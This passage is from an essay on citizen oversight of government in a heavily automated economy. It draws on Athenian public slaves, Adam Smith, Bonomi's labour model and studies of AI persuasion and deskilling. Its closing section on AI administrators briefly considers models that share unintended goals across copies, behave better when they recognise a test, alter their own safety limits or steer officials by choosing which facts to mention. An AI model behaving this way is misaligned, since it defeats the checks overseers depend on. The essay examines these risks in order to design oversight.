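Later trials have tested other parts of the process. In early 2025 the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county asked residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas through Polis, a website where users vote on one another's short statements. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit summarised the results. For most of the ideas, at least 80% of those who voted were in favour. The turnout was large for a local consultation, but voting on a statement takes a few seconds and doesn't require anyone to weigh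 one idea against another.

AI might also put some people off taking part. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025). People were less willing to join a discussion that AI would help to run than one run by humans, and they expected lower quality from it. The effect was weaker among those with a favourable view of AI, so using AI might change the mix of people who join. But the survey measured expectations, and people may change their minds after trying such a discussion.

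*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces designs for more ambitious assistants that would check facts during a discussion, point out contradictions and help people build their arguments. One contributor, Serge Sharoff, observes that debates favour people who already know the right vocabulary, and suggests that AI could help others turn their own experience into an argument. This could make a citizens' panel much fairer, provided the system does not change what people meant without their noticing.

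### More time and harder questions

John Tasioulas, in Engelsberg Ideas, asks whether citizens of a modern state would have the opportunity, desire and information to take part in politics on a large scale. An AI-run economy would largely solve the problem of opportunity. People without jobs could serve full-time for a year, as Poseidippos did, and work through several departments instead of studying one topic for a few weekends.

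Citizens overseeing an AI-run government would have much harder matters to review, though. Somin (2009) argues in *Democracy and Political Knowledge in Ancient Athens* that Athens coped with political ignorance largely because its electorate was small and its government did very few things. Councillors could see for themselves whether a warship was in its shed or a horse was lame. An AI-run government might make millions of decisions a day about benefits, medical treatment and electricity.

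Volume is the easier part of this problem, because citizens can check a random sample. Suppose an AI system decides ten million benefit claims a year and gets 5% of them wrong. A panel that examined 1,000 randomly chosen claims would probably estimate the error rate to within about one and a half percentage points, and the same sample size would be enough for a hundred million claims. One person checking ten claims a day could finish in 100 days. The panel would have to draw the sample itself, because whoever ran the system would have an interest in choosing favorable ones.

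Sampling only works if the panel can recognise a mistake. Schneier, in *Reimagining Democracy* (2025), asks what will happen when AI tools suggest policies beyond human understanding. People might accept them because they work, or reject a system in which humans are "only nominally in charge". In Thucydides' version of the funeral speech, Pericles claims that Athenians can judge a policy even if they cannot originate one, and Shalizi thinks this is one of democracy's real strengths. But Athenians judged policies that other people had devised, after hearing rivals attack them. A panel that could not follow an AI system's reasoning would have to judge the system's policies by their results, which might take decades to appear for a pension system or a power grid.

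Harder subjects also make rotation less efficient. If a new member needs nine months to understand a subject, a one-year term leaves three months of useful work. A three-year term leaves 27 months, but it cuts the number of people who can serve to a third. In Athens, that would have reduced the share of citizens who ever sat on the Council from about a half to about a sixth. Longer terms would also give officials more time to win members over. Replacing a third of the members at a time, as East Belgium does, lets experienced members teach new ones but also lets them dominate, which Athens avoided by replacing everyone at once.

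A society with plenty of free time could instead create many councils and give each a narrow subject that its members could learn in a few weeks. Somebody would then have to decide which council handled each subject, and problems that involved several subjects might go unnoticed. In Athens the Council of 500 could notice such problems because the same men dealt with the ships, the grain and the money.

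## What citizens may stop knowing when they stop working

People learn things at work that help them judge a government. A nurse sees what happens when a hospital runs short of beds, and a lorry driver knows which roads need repair. In an AI-run economy, citizens would no longer learn these things on the job, yet they would have to oversee harder decisions than today's. The effect would depend on how much of their political knowledge now comes from work, and on whether AI advisers could replace that knowledge.

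### Adam Smith's warning

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that most people's minds are "necessarily formed by their ordinary employments". A man who spends his life on one or two simple operations never has to think his way out of a difficulty, so he loses the habit of thinking. Smith believed such a man could not judge "the great and extensive interests of his country", and that most working people would end up this way unless the government made some effort to prevent it. He contrasted these workers with hunters and shepherds, who did many kinds of work and could see for themselves how well their chiefs led them. Among such people, he wrote, every man was "in some measure a statesman".

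This is a sweeping view of labourers, many of whom follow politics closely. It is also an argument against narrow work rather than idleness. Smith thought the best understanding belonged to the few people "attached to no particular occupation", who had the time and inclination to study other people's occupations. If he was right, the end of paid work might improve citizens' judgement by freeing them from repetitive jobs.

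But those few could study an enormous variety of occupations and talk to the people who did them. A curious citizen who visited a fully automated port could ask only the AI system that ran it. Smith also thought that the abilities of the few might contribute very little to the government of their society unless they happened to hold some special position.

### Bonomi's port

In *The Division of Understanding* (2026), the economist Giampaolo Bonomi turns Smith's warning into a mathematical model. In the model, firms decide how to divide work, which determines what workers know. Workers then vote using that knowledge, and politicians try harder when more voters can recognise a good policy.

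Bonomi's main example is a port. A customs specialist needs to understand inspections, and a terminal operator needs to know how to load and unload ships. Somebody else must work out how a slow inspection will delay the next ship and the next train. The customs specialist is well placed to judge a new inspection rule. But a voter judging a plan to expand the port needs to know how inspections, berths and railways affect one another, and most of the port's workers have never had to learn that.

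To measure how much coordination a job involves, Bonomi looks at how its required knowledge divides among different fields:

d(p) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is one field's share of the knowledge the job requires. The result is the chance that two randomly chosen pieces of that knowledge come from different fields. A job that requires only customs knowledge scores 1 − 1² = 0. A job that is half customs and half terminal operations scores 1 − (¼ + ¼) = ½. If the whole port draws equally on customs, terminal operations and inland transport, it scores 1 − (1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) = ⅔.

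For every unit of hands-on work, the port therefore needs two-thirds of a unit of coordination. In the most efficient arrangement, a few port-wide coordinators do one-sixth of a unit, just enough to let people with narrower knowledge take over. Coordinators who know two fields each do the remaining half unit, and specialists do the hands-on work.

Broad jobs take longer because people have to switch between subjects. In one of Bonomi's examples, work that needs two fields takes 1.5 times as long as work that needs one, and work that needs three takes twice as long. The table applies these figures to the port. Its last column shows how well each group understands the expansion plan, from 0 to 1, calculated with Bonomi's formula.

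| Workers | Work | Labour needed | Share of workforce | Understanding of the expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1 | 1 | 48% | 0 |
| Two-field coordinators | ½ | ¾ | 36% | 0 |
| Port-wide coordinators | ⅙ | ⅓ | 16% | 0.5 |

The zeros come from Bonomi's strict assumption that a voter's understanding of an issue depends on the required field they know least about. Someone who knows two of the three fields perfectly but nothing about the third therefore scores zero. Port-wide coordinators know all three in the right proportions, but they score only 0.5 because combining three subjects is as slow for a voter as for a worker. The average across the workforce is 0.08. Coordinators have no advantage on a question about customs alone, where each of the three groups averages one-third.

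The last step is an election between two candidates, who each decide how much effort to put into designing policy. Bonomi gives the chance that a voter chooses the first candidate as

e₁ᵇ / (e₁ᵇ + e₂ᵇ)

where e₁ and e₂ are the candidates' efforts and b is the voter's understanding. Suppose the expansion is the only issue and one candidate has worked twice as hard on it as the other. A port-wide coordinator, with b = 0.5, votes for the harder-working candidate 59% of the time. A specialist, with b = 0, might as well toss a coin. Candidates gain few votes from good policy in such an electorate, so they put less effort into it. Bonomi assumes that the quality of policy is proportional to average understanding raised to some power between 0 and 1. If the power is ½, halving voters' understanding lowers the quality of policy by 29%.

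Real voters also learn from school, newspapers and their neighbours, so the figure of 0.08 does not measure how well anyone understands an actual port. The model is more useful for comparing ways of organising work and for explaining why firms might choose a bad one.

### Why wages do not reward political knowledge

Suppose a customs officer could spend her evenings studying railways instead of customs law. She would be slightly worse at her job and earn £200 a year less. She would also be a better-informed voter, which would improve local government by an amount worth a penny a year to each of 100,000 residents, or £1,000 in total. Since she would lose £200 and gain only a penny herself, she keeps studying customs law.

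Her employer has no reason to pay her to do otherwise, because the firm's influence on the election is also tiny and a rival that trained its staff more narrowly would have lower costs. Bonomi proves that firms in a competitive market will organise work to use the least labour, whatever the effect on voters' knowledge. This does no harm if every political issue belongs to a single field. The loss grows as more issues involve several fields, and it is greatest where politicians respond strongly to informed voters.

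The coordinators could tell everyone else what they know. When a policy benefits everyone equally, they have good reason to, since better-informed neighbours mean better government. But an expansion plan also includes access roads and contracts, which politicians can direct to particular groups. Politicians will favour the well-informed groups, because their votes depend most on what is offered. Bonomi finds that if enough public spending can be targeted this way, an informed group does better by keeping its analysis to itself, even when sharing it would take no money or effort. That would be a concern in a highly automated economy where only a few people still understood how the main systems worked.

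### Which jobs AI takes

In this model, AI can improve or weaken voters' understanding, depending on whose work it does. If AI takes over specialists' tasks, more of the remaining human jobs involve coordination, so average understanding rises. If it takes over coordination, people move into narrower jobs and average understanding falls. The table shows the results for the three-field port when AI replaces 8% of human labour and everyone it displaces finds another job there. As before, the expansion is the only issue, and the power for the quality of policy is ½.

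| | Port-wide coordinators' share of workers | Average understanding | Quality of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 16% | 0.080 | 100 |
| AI does specialists' work | 17% | 0.087 | 104 |
| AI does port-wide coordination | 9% | 0.043 | 74 |

Output rises by about 9% in both cases, so a firm would have no financial reason to prefer one to the other. If AI saved even slightly more labour in coordination, firms would use it there, although the town would be better off if they automated the specialists' work. Bonomi leaves open which kind of work AI will replace more easily.

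Bonomi also checks whether people know more about policies close to their work. In a Dutch survey, people answered an average of 49% of questions about parental leave and other family policies correctly. The same person's accuracy was 1.63 percentage points higher on questions one standard deviation closer to their occupation. In a European Central Bank survey, workers who supervised a team knew more about inflation and the bank's role, by 2.57 points, and so did those who contributed to strategy or investment decisions. The difference shrank to 1.30 points when Bonomi compared the same workers in years when they had different duties.

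Bonomi says that neither result shows cause and effect. Someone who takes an interest in the economy may be more likely to become a manager, for instance. The differences are also small, so even if work caused all of them, they would suggest that a person's particular job adds only a little to what they know about policy. Both results come only from people with jobs, so they cannot show how much people learn from having a job at all. The surveys also tested knowledge of facts, whereas the model is about judging how a policy will work.

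Applying any of this to an AI-run economy is an extrapolation. Bonomi's theorem on AI assumes that displaced workers find new jobs and that some human work remains. He averages understanding across workers, so the average is undefined when no workers are left. Its value just before that point would depend on which jobs AI automated first. If AI automated the port from the narrowest jobs upwards, the last workers would all be port-wide coordinators, and average understanding of the expansion would reach 0.5 just before the last job disappeared. If AI started with the port-wide coordinators, average understanding would fall to zero while most people were still at work.

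The idea that people learn what they have a reason to learn still applies when citizens don't work. Without wages, the customs officer would no longer lose £200 by studying railways, but she would also no longer have a reason to learn about customs. Citizens might know about more subjects than workers do today, or they might know very little, depending on what other reasons they had to learn. Athens gave its councillors a reason by making them responsible for ships, grain and money during the same year.

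### The case for AI advisers

Citizens might not need to know as much if each had an expert to consult. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) describes a hopeful future in which anyone can ask an AI agent whether the evidence supports a politician's claim and whether it contradicts what the politician said last year. Such checks now take time and expertise. Politicians might make fewer dubious claims if they knew that thousands of people could check them within minutes.

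Page gives the example of Operação Serenata de Amor, a project activists started in Brazil in 2016. It used software called Rosie to look through the expenses of members of parliament and publish suspicious claims. He also cites an experiment with around 3,000 people, in which those who used AI to investigate political questions got better at telling true information from false, but only by about as much as those who used an ordinary internet search. The experiment is good evidence that AI can inform people, but it suggests that AI was a convenient alternative to existing tools rather than a great improvement on them.

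People who use AI to learn about politics often feel that it helps. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a chatbot that gave voting advice mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better afterward, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. But these were their own impressions, and people who already liked AI or were frequent users of it reported the largest gains.

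Most people don't use AI to check on politicians. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined conversations that touched on politics, including taxes, courts and public services. Nearly 90% of what users asked for was information, writing or help with documents, and much of this was paperwork that governments require. An AI system that helps someone appeal a tax bill may be very valuable to them, but it does not put them in a position to oversee the tax office.

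Page's hopeful future also depends on each person's AI serving that person. He thinks competition and transparency would have to stop AI companies from slanting what their systems tell people. He also describes a bad outcome in which the state uses AI to watch everyone. East Germany's secret police needed about one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants, whereas an AI system could follow each citizen and read what they asked their chatbot. People who suspected this would hesitate to ask whether a minister had stolen anything.

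### How persuasive an adviser can be

An AI adviser could change people's minds without informing them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed British policy questions by text with an AI system or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers did worse than the debaters. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After eight hours of this, AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

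AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. It made about 37 factual claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a human's, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner got wrong (a correlation of 0.05), and they felt they had learned a lot just as often after false claims as after true ones. This is a reason to discount the voting-advice users' impression that they had learned something.

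AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). If citizens' knowledge declined, AI might persuade them somewhat more easily. But among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The participants had agreed to a conversation with a partner who argued a case, but in ordinary life people mostly ask chatbots about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. Over eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some voters' views of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used a normal version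 for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The covert version moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, an estimate too uncertain to rule out no effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. About 40% of the people with the covert chatbot never saw it mention basic income, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to give it more chances to do so. Those who did usually saw a sentence or two about it in a conversation about something else. Some users also noticed the chatbot's slant, and on average, users of the covert version rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

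The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended. But even among people who had talked about a suitable topic within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was less than a third as large as the open one. Velez and colleagues point out other limits. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive. Participants had used the chatbot for just four weeks beforehand, and they knew they were in a study.

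The experiment is reassuring about ordinary chatbot users, who seldom discuss politics, but much less so about citizens who oversee government. Velez and colleagues cite a count by Anthropic, made a few weeks before the 2026 midterms, in which only about 0.5% of American conversations with its model Claude concerned elections or voting. But a citizen on a panel that reviews pension policy would have to ask an AI adviser about pensions at length and in detail, and would expect a recommendation. Those conversations would be much more like the ones in which AI beat world-champion debaters.

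If citizens lived on a basic income funded by machine income, the companies that owned the machines would have a direct interest in persuading them to accept less. Velez and colleagues think outsiders could catch a biased chatbot by repeatedly asking it the same questions and watching for changes in its answers. This would work best against a sudden change. A chatbot slanted from the start would give consistent answers, so auditors would need another way to know what a fair answer looked like.

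### Losing practice

Relying on AI can also make people worse at working without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems. Some participants had a chatbot that could give them the answers, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. Those who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these last problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone, and were more likely to give up on a problem.

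That gap is probably too large, because the researchers had excluded people who couldn't do basic fractions, but some of these would have passed with the chatbot's help and stayed in the AI group. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a test beforehand to prevent this, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and people who had worked alone solved 77%. Within the AI group, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. Part of this difference may reflect who they were, since people chose how to use the chatbot, although the groups had done similarly well on the first test.

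Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, also found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once that help was gone, and that those who had reasoned more for themselves improved more. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), board game players who had AI help finished with about 27 of the 64 discs, compared with 22 for players without help. When they later played alone, the players who had been helped had no reliable advantage, and those who had done best with AI tended to do worst.

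These experiments used short tasks, and the fraction sessions lasted about fifteen minutes. Participants weren't paid for getting the fractions right, and none of the tasks involved judging a government. A small drop in performance just after losing a tool might disappear with an hour's practice, or it might build up over years of use. The results also give little reason to worry about skills that people can safely give up. Most people have forgotten how to do long division by hand and manage well with a calculator.

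An overseer's position is different because they are supposed to check the machine. Someone who could examine a budget only by asking an AI system whether it was sound could not tell when the system was wrong. Success with AI could hide this problem for a long time. Wu and colleagues found that people's scores with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. A panel that had approved a hundred well-argued reports might look highly competent, even to its own members, until its AI adviser misled it.

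### Calvisius Sabinus and his slaves

In about 63 CE, the Roman philosopher Seneca told a story about Calvisius Sabinus, a very rich man who confused having access to knowledge with having it. Sabinus had such a bad memory that he forgot the names of Homer's heroes, but he wanted to seem learned. He bought a slave who knew all of Homer by heart, another who knew Hesiod, and one for each of nine lyric poets. If he couldn't find the slave he wanted, he had one trained.

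At dinner these slaves stood at the foot of his couch and supplied lines for him to repeat, though he often got stuck in the middle of a word. When he said they had cost him 100,000 sesterces each, a guest named Satellius replied that the same number of bookcases would have been cheaper. But Sabinus believed that "what any member of his household knew, he himself knew also". Satellius then advised him to take up wrestling. Sabinus, who was pale, thin and ill, protested that he could barely stay alive, and Satellius told him to consider how many healthy slaves he had.

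Seneca's moral was about self-improvement, that nobody can "borrow or buy a sound mind", but the story applies equally well to advice. Sabinus had access to more Greek poetry than almost anyone in Rome, but if one of his slaves had recited a line wrongly or made one up, he would have repeated it to his guests. To catch the mistake, he would have had to know some Homer himself, or at least ask a second slave who had learned the poem separately.

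The classicist Jacqueline Arthur-Montagne (2026), in *Slaves and Other "Artificial Intelligences"*, compares Seneca's reason for telling this story with her own reasons for warning students about ChatGPT. She also describes Herodes Atticus, a Roman senator whose son could not learn the alphabet. Herodes had the son brought up with 24 enslaved boys, each named after a letter. Herodes and Sabinus both exploited other people's minds, but Herodes wanted his son to learn to read, while Sabinus only wanted the lines. This is similar to the difference between asking the chatbot for hints and asking it for answers in the fraction experiment.

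In *One Person, One Bot*, Liat Lavi (2025) proposes giving each person an AI delegate that would learn their opinions and vote for them on every law, though they could step in whenever they liked. This could put every citizen in Sabinus's position. Lavi argues that it would make direct democracy possible in a large country, since nobody has time to read every bill. She also worries that someone might manipulate the delegates, and that the people in power would never agree to the plan. Another difficulty is that citizens who had stopped following the votes could not tell whether their delegate still represented them. If a few votes went against their wishes, the delegate might have voted wrongly, or the majority might simply have disagreed with them. David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, similarly fears "automated plebiscites", in which AI speeds up popular votes while weakening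 the discussion behind them.

Citizens can use an expert's advice sensibly without knowing as much as the expert. Patients can ask for a second opinion, and Athenian voters heard rival speakers attack each other's plans. Suppose each of two AI advisers misses 10% of the bad decisions it reviews. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about 1%. If they are copies of the same model, they may both miss the same 10%, and their agreement will give people false reassurance. A city that relied on AI advisers would need several, from developers with different interests. It would also need citizens who could follow the advisers' disagreements well enough to decide what to check next.

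Smith's remedy for dull work was schooling. He wanted the state to pay part of the cost of parish schools that taught reading, writing, arithmetic and some geometry and mechanics, and to examine people before they could set up in a trade. Bonomi also recommends a broad education, because it helps people judge matters that their jobs give them no reason to understand. But without jobs, an examination for entering a trade would motivate nobody, and a government would have to give people another reason to study.

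Public service could give citizens both a reason to keep weighing evidence for themselves and practice in doing so. A panel reviewing benefit claims, for example, might decide its first fifty cases before consulting an adviser or seeing the AI system's decisions. Members could then compare their decisions with the system's and investigate each disagreement.

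## Expert administrators without political rights

Athenian officials depended on *demosioi*, slaves owned by the city, who knew more than they did. These slaves kept the officials' records and checked their money, and could stay in their posts for many years, while most officials left after one. The slaves had no vote and could not speak in the Assembly, so Athens is an early case of a government whose administrators had expertise but no political rights.

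### What the public slaves did

In *The Single Body of the City*, the historian Paulin Ismard (2014) pieces together the slaves' work from inscriptions and courtroom speeches. Some worked in the archive in the shrine of the Mother of the Gods, beside the marketplace, where they filed and copied the city's documents and retrieved them for officials. A citizen secretary was in charge, but Ismard infers that he left most of the filing and copying to the slaves.

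Other slaves kept accounts. In 353/2 BCE the Athenians assigned a slave named Eucles to list everything in a storehouse on the Acropolis. Slaves also tracked the equipment in the naval arsenals and travelled with generals to record what the generals spent. When an official's accounts were audited, the city could compare them with a slave's record, so these men helped check the officials who gave them orders. Slaves also ran the draw for jurors and counted the votes in the courts.

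Anyone who keeps records can also falsify them. In the first century CE, a Roman governor had a public slave named Tryphon whipped for making additions and deletions in the archives of Tlos, a city in what is now south-western Turkey. Long service also brought influence. At Akmonia, also in Roman Asia Minor, a slave named Hermogenes counted the Assembly's votes for seventeen years. The historian Gustave Glotz thought that such men had a "hidden power" over the officials who were supposedly their masters.

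Athens bought most of its public slaves in the market. It usually sold the slaves it confiscated from debtors, apparently for fear that their old ties in the city would make them less loyal. For some jobs the Assembly or the Council picked a particular slave by show of hands, so citizens must have known who was good at what. The slaves received pay similar to an official's, and those who served the Council had reserved seats at the theatre.

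Most public slaves were not experts, however. They swept streets, hauled stone and worked in the mint. Several hundred formed a police force of archers, which may have grown from 300 men to about 1,000 by the late fifth century.

### The coin tester

The law Athens passed in 375/4 BCE is the most informative document on how citizens controlled a slave with expert knowledge. *Athenian Currency in the Late Fifth and Early Fourth Century B.C.* (Giovannini 1975) describes an emergency in which Athenians no longer trusted their own coins and sometimes refused them. Foreign mints were copying the city's silver coins, often in good metal, while forgers put a thin layer of silver over bronze or lead.

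The law survives almost complete on a marble slab that archaeologists found in the marketplace in 1970. *An Athenian Law on Silver Coinage* (Stroud 1974) is the first edition of the text, and Attic Inscriptions Online's *Law on approvers (dokimastai) of silver coinage, 375/4 BC* is a more recent translation. Athens already had a public slave who tested coins. The law set out his duties and added a second tester at the port of Piraeus. If the Council had no suitable slave for the new post, it was to buy one. Stroud suggests that it might have looked for one at a bank or a silversmith's, since the work required skill.

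The city tester sat among the money-changers' tables every day except when people were making payments to the state, when he worked in the Council chamber. If a coin was silver and had the official Athenian stamp, he approved it and sellers had to accept it. If it was a foreign copy in good silver, he gave it back to its owner. The stone is damaged here, so Stroud's view that sellers had to accept these copies too is only one possible reading. If the coin had a bronze or lead core or was otherwise debased, the tester cut through it on the spot and deposited it with the Council as sacred property of the Mother of the Gods. Of the 22 plated Athenian coins that Stroud knew from the marketplace excavations, three had a deep gash across the face, and two of those came from right beside the goddess's shrine.

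The law punished everyone who could make the scheme fail:

| Person | Offence | Penalty | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| City tester | Leaving his post, or not testing as the law required | 50 lashes | The conveners of the People, a board of citizens |
| Free seller | Refusing an approved coin | Loss of the goods on sale that day | Market officials up to 10 drachmas, a jury above that |
| Slave seller | Refusing an approved coin | 50 lashes, probably as well as loss of the goods | The same |
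| Supervising official | Not enforcing the law | Removal from office and a fine of up to 500 drachmas | The Council, after a complaint by any qualified citizen |

The conveners were a board of thirty who also helped to supervise pay at the Assembly. The tester's judgement was final in the marketplace, but he could not punish a seller who ignored it. Citizens handled punishment, and an informer who won his case received half the proceeds.

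The conveners probably knew far less about silver than the tester did, but they could check much of his work. They could see whether he was in his seat, and a copy of the law stood nearby for his customers to read. When he condemned a coin, cutting it open showed everyone whether he was right. His approvals were harder to check, because a forgery that he passed went back into circulation whole. A private banker's tester might catch the forgery later, but by then it could be impossible to say who had approved it, so a tester who took bribes would have done best to approve bad coins.

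### Ismard's thesis

Ismard's *Democracy's Slaves* (2017; French original 2015) argues that Athens gave expert work to slaves so that expertise would not bring political power. The city replaced its officials every year, so it needed permanent administrators. Citizens in those posts might have claimed a larger say in government because they understood it better. A slave could know just as much, but he could not vote or stand for office, and he had no respectable way to turn his knowledge into authority. According to Ismard, relying on slaves also let the Athenians believe that they ruled themselves directly, with no separate state apparatus above them.

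In Plato's *Statesman*, the speakers consider whether clerks with long experience of public business might rival rulers in the true art of government, but reject the idea because clerks are servants. Ismard sees this as a common Greek attitude, though a philosopher's dialogue is weak evidence for why Athenian voters decided to buy an enslaved coin tester.

Reviewers have admired the book but doubted much of its argument. Demont, in *L'esclave-expert et le citoyen* (2015), objects that the sources identify only a few slaves as real experts, chiefly the coin testers and a clerk in a sanctuary. Much of the other evidence comes from elsewhere, and Hunt (2016), in *Paulin Ismard*, points out that it is scattered over many centuries and several systems of government, and that Ismard sometimes treats it as if it all described the same institution. If non-democratic cities also used public slaves,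 the wish to protect democracy from experts cannot fully explain the practice.

Athens also had powerful citizen experts. Demont names Eubulus and Lycurgus in finance, and Pericles, whom the Athenians elected general year after year. Hunt adds that in Thucydides, Pericles reassures the Athenians about the coming war by giving detailed figures for their money and troops, which is close to the knowledge Ismard attributes only to slaves. Nicomachus, who spent years transcribing the city's laws, was also a citizen, although his enemies called him a public slave's son. Demont's most important objection is that Ismard leaves out public speaking. Athenian politicians led by persuading the Assembly, which required both speaking skill and knowledge of public business.

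Peter Green offers a simpler explanation in the London Review of Books (2017). Upper-class Athenians despised technical work so much that they needed no protection from ambitious technicians. Rival politicians also expected one another to cheat, so they preferred outsiders to run the mint and the archives. Green thinks slaves had a reputation for honesty because the city could flog them and prevented them from founding families of administrators. The claim about families is too strong, since Ismard mentions a slave named Demetrius who listed the offerings at a shrine in the third century, and six years later another Demetrius, probably his son, seems to have had the same job.

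The critics are right that Athens did not keep experts out of politics. Citizens could use their expertise to gain influence, but they had to win voters' support in public and could later lose it. Public slaves held jobs in which a person could build up knowledge for years without having to persuade anyone. Ismard's theory is most convincing for these jobs, although cost, snobbery and distrust between politicians may explain equally well why Athens gave them to slaves.

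### When unfree servants took power

Slaves and former slaves have sometimes become very powerful. Ismard notes that kings in Africa, China and the Islamic world often chose slaves as administrators because slaves had no noble family to promote. In some of these kingdoms, royal slaves began passing their positions to relatives, built their own networks and took over the state.

Rome's early emperors relied on freedmen, former slaves who had become citizens but could not hold the traditional high offices. Under Claudius, who ruled from 41 to 54 CE, Narcissus handled the emperor's letters and Pallas his accounts. The historian Tacitus reports that Pallas had a fortune of 300 million sesterces, 300 times the minimum for a senator. In 48 CE, when Claudius's wife Messalina went through a wedding ceremony with another man, Narcissus took command of the imperial guard for a day and had her killed.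 But the freedmen's power depended on Claudius. Narcissus died soon after him, and the next emperor, Nero, dismissed Pallas within a few months.

Egypt's Mamluks went much further and seized power themselves. In the 1240s the sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought about a thousand enslaved boys and young men, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and had them trained as cavalry on an island in the Nile. Mamluks usually gained their freedom after training but stayed with their regiment. After the sultan died, his Mamluks murdered his heir in 1250 and put one of their own commanders on the throne. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottoman conquest of 1517.

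| | Athenian public slaves | Claudius's freedmen | Mamluks in 1250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | Police archers only, in a city of armed citizens | None of their own | Among the best cavalry in the region |
| Master | Boards of citizens that changed every year | One emperor | One sultan |
| Numbers | 1,000 to 2,000, by Ismard's estimate | A few at the top, with large staffs | About 1,000 in the leading regiment |
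| Cohesion | Little, since they did separate jobs | Little, since they were rivals | High, since they trained and lived together |

Numbers explain very little here, because Athens may have had as many public slaves as the sultan had men in his best regiment. How well each group was armed relative to everyone else mattered more. The Athenian archers had bows and whips, and there is no record of them trying to seize the city. They would have faced thousands of citizens with armour, military training and a fleet. Most Egyptians had no comparable means of resisting the Mamluks.

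The freedmen had influence because they had access to a single ruler. By winning Claudius's trust, Narcissus could affect any decision Claudius made. An Athenian slave who won over one official could gain little from him and would have to start again with his successor. Hunt reports Ismard's view that public slaves also lacked the shared identity that made some royal slaves dangerous, partly because they did not usually fight in wars.

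Preventing slaves from passing on their positions was not enough to keep Egypt safe, though Green thinks it kept Athens safe. The Mamluk regiments mostly excluded their members' sons and kept buying boys from abroad, and loyalty to the regiment replaced loyalty to a family.

### AI systems as administrators

Like a public slave in Athens, an AI administrator (an AI system that does a government's clerical and technical work) would have no vote and would stay while officials come and go. In most other ways, it would be harder to control than a public slave.

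The coin tester was more expert than his overseers in one narrow subject, whereas an AI administrator might be more expert in everything it handled. Its reasoning could also be hard to inspect. Pournaras and colleagues warn that governments often use black-box algorithms whose actions are hard to explain. Overseers would therefore need a way to check an AI system's decisions, as cutting open a coin checked the tester's. A system that refuses someone a disability benefit, for example, could be required to attach the rule it applied and the medical evidence it used, so that a panel could reopen the case. Like the tester's, its approvals would need more attention than its refusals, because an overpaid contractor won't complain the way a claimant who loses a benefit will.

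A faster administrator can make more errors before anyone notices. A careless coin tester could pass only as many bad coins as people brought to his table. An AI system that decides ten million benefit claims a year handles about 27,000 a day. If it began misapplying a rule and its overseers met once a month, it could repeat the mistake in more than 800,000 claims before they found out. An automatic pause whenever the refusal rate moves by more than a percentage point in a day would help, as long as the system could not change that limit itself.

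Athens had two testers, who could each notice different forgeries, whereas copies of one AI model may share the same mistakes. If the model picked up a goal its developers did not intend, every copy could share it. The copies could then have something like the Mamluks' cohesion without ever having lived together. Copying also helps overseers, who can test one copy on thousands of invented cases before trusting the rest with real ones, though a capable model might recognise the test and behave better during it. A government could reduce these risks by using unrelated models for different jobs and limiting what they can send one another.

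Athens's public slaves could not address the Assembly, but officials would constantly ask AI administrators for advice. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems changed people's minds in text conversations more than elite human debaters did, so an AI administrator could gain the kind of influence Athens left to citizen politicians. Governments could separate administration from advocacy. The system that runs the pension scheme, for example, would supply records and answer factual questions, while people or rival systems would argue about what to do. This separation would be difficult to enforce, because a system can also persuade people by choosing which facts to mention.

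The greatest difference may be continuing dependence on a private supplier. If Athens bought its tester from a banker, the banker had no further claim on him. A government that rents an AI system depends every day on the company that supplies it, and the company could raise the price, change the model or withdraw it during a dispute. The Athenians worried about slaves who still had ties to a former master, and a rented AI system would still have ties to its maker. Owning a copy of the model and the computers to run it would reduce this dependence, but officials would still need someone to repair and update the system.

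Athens could probably have managed without its public slaves, though badly, because bankers and silversmiths could test coins and many citizens could read and keep accounts. In an AI-run economy, people might lose such skills within a generation, and they could then no longer credibly threaten to switch off the administrator. A government could keep some people in practice by having them run one district's benefit office without AI for a month each year. The office would be slower and make more mistakes, and politicians would be tempted to cite this as a reason to end the exercise.

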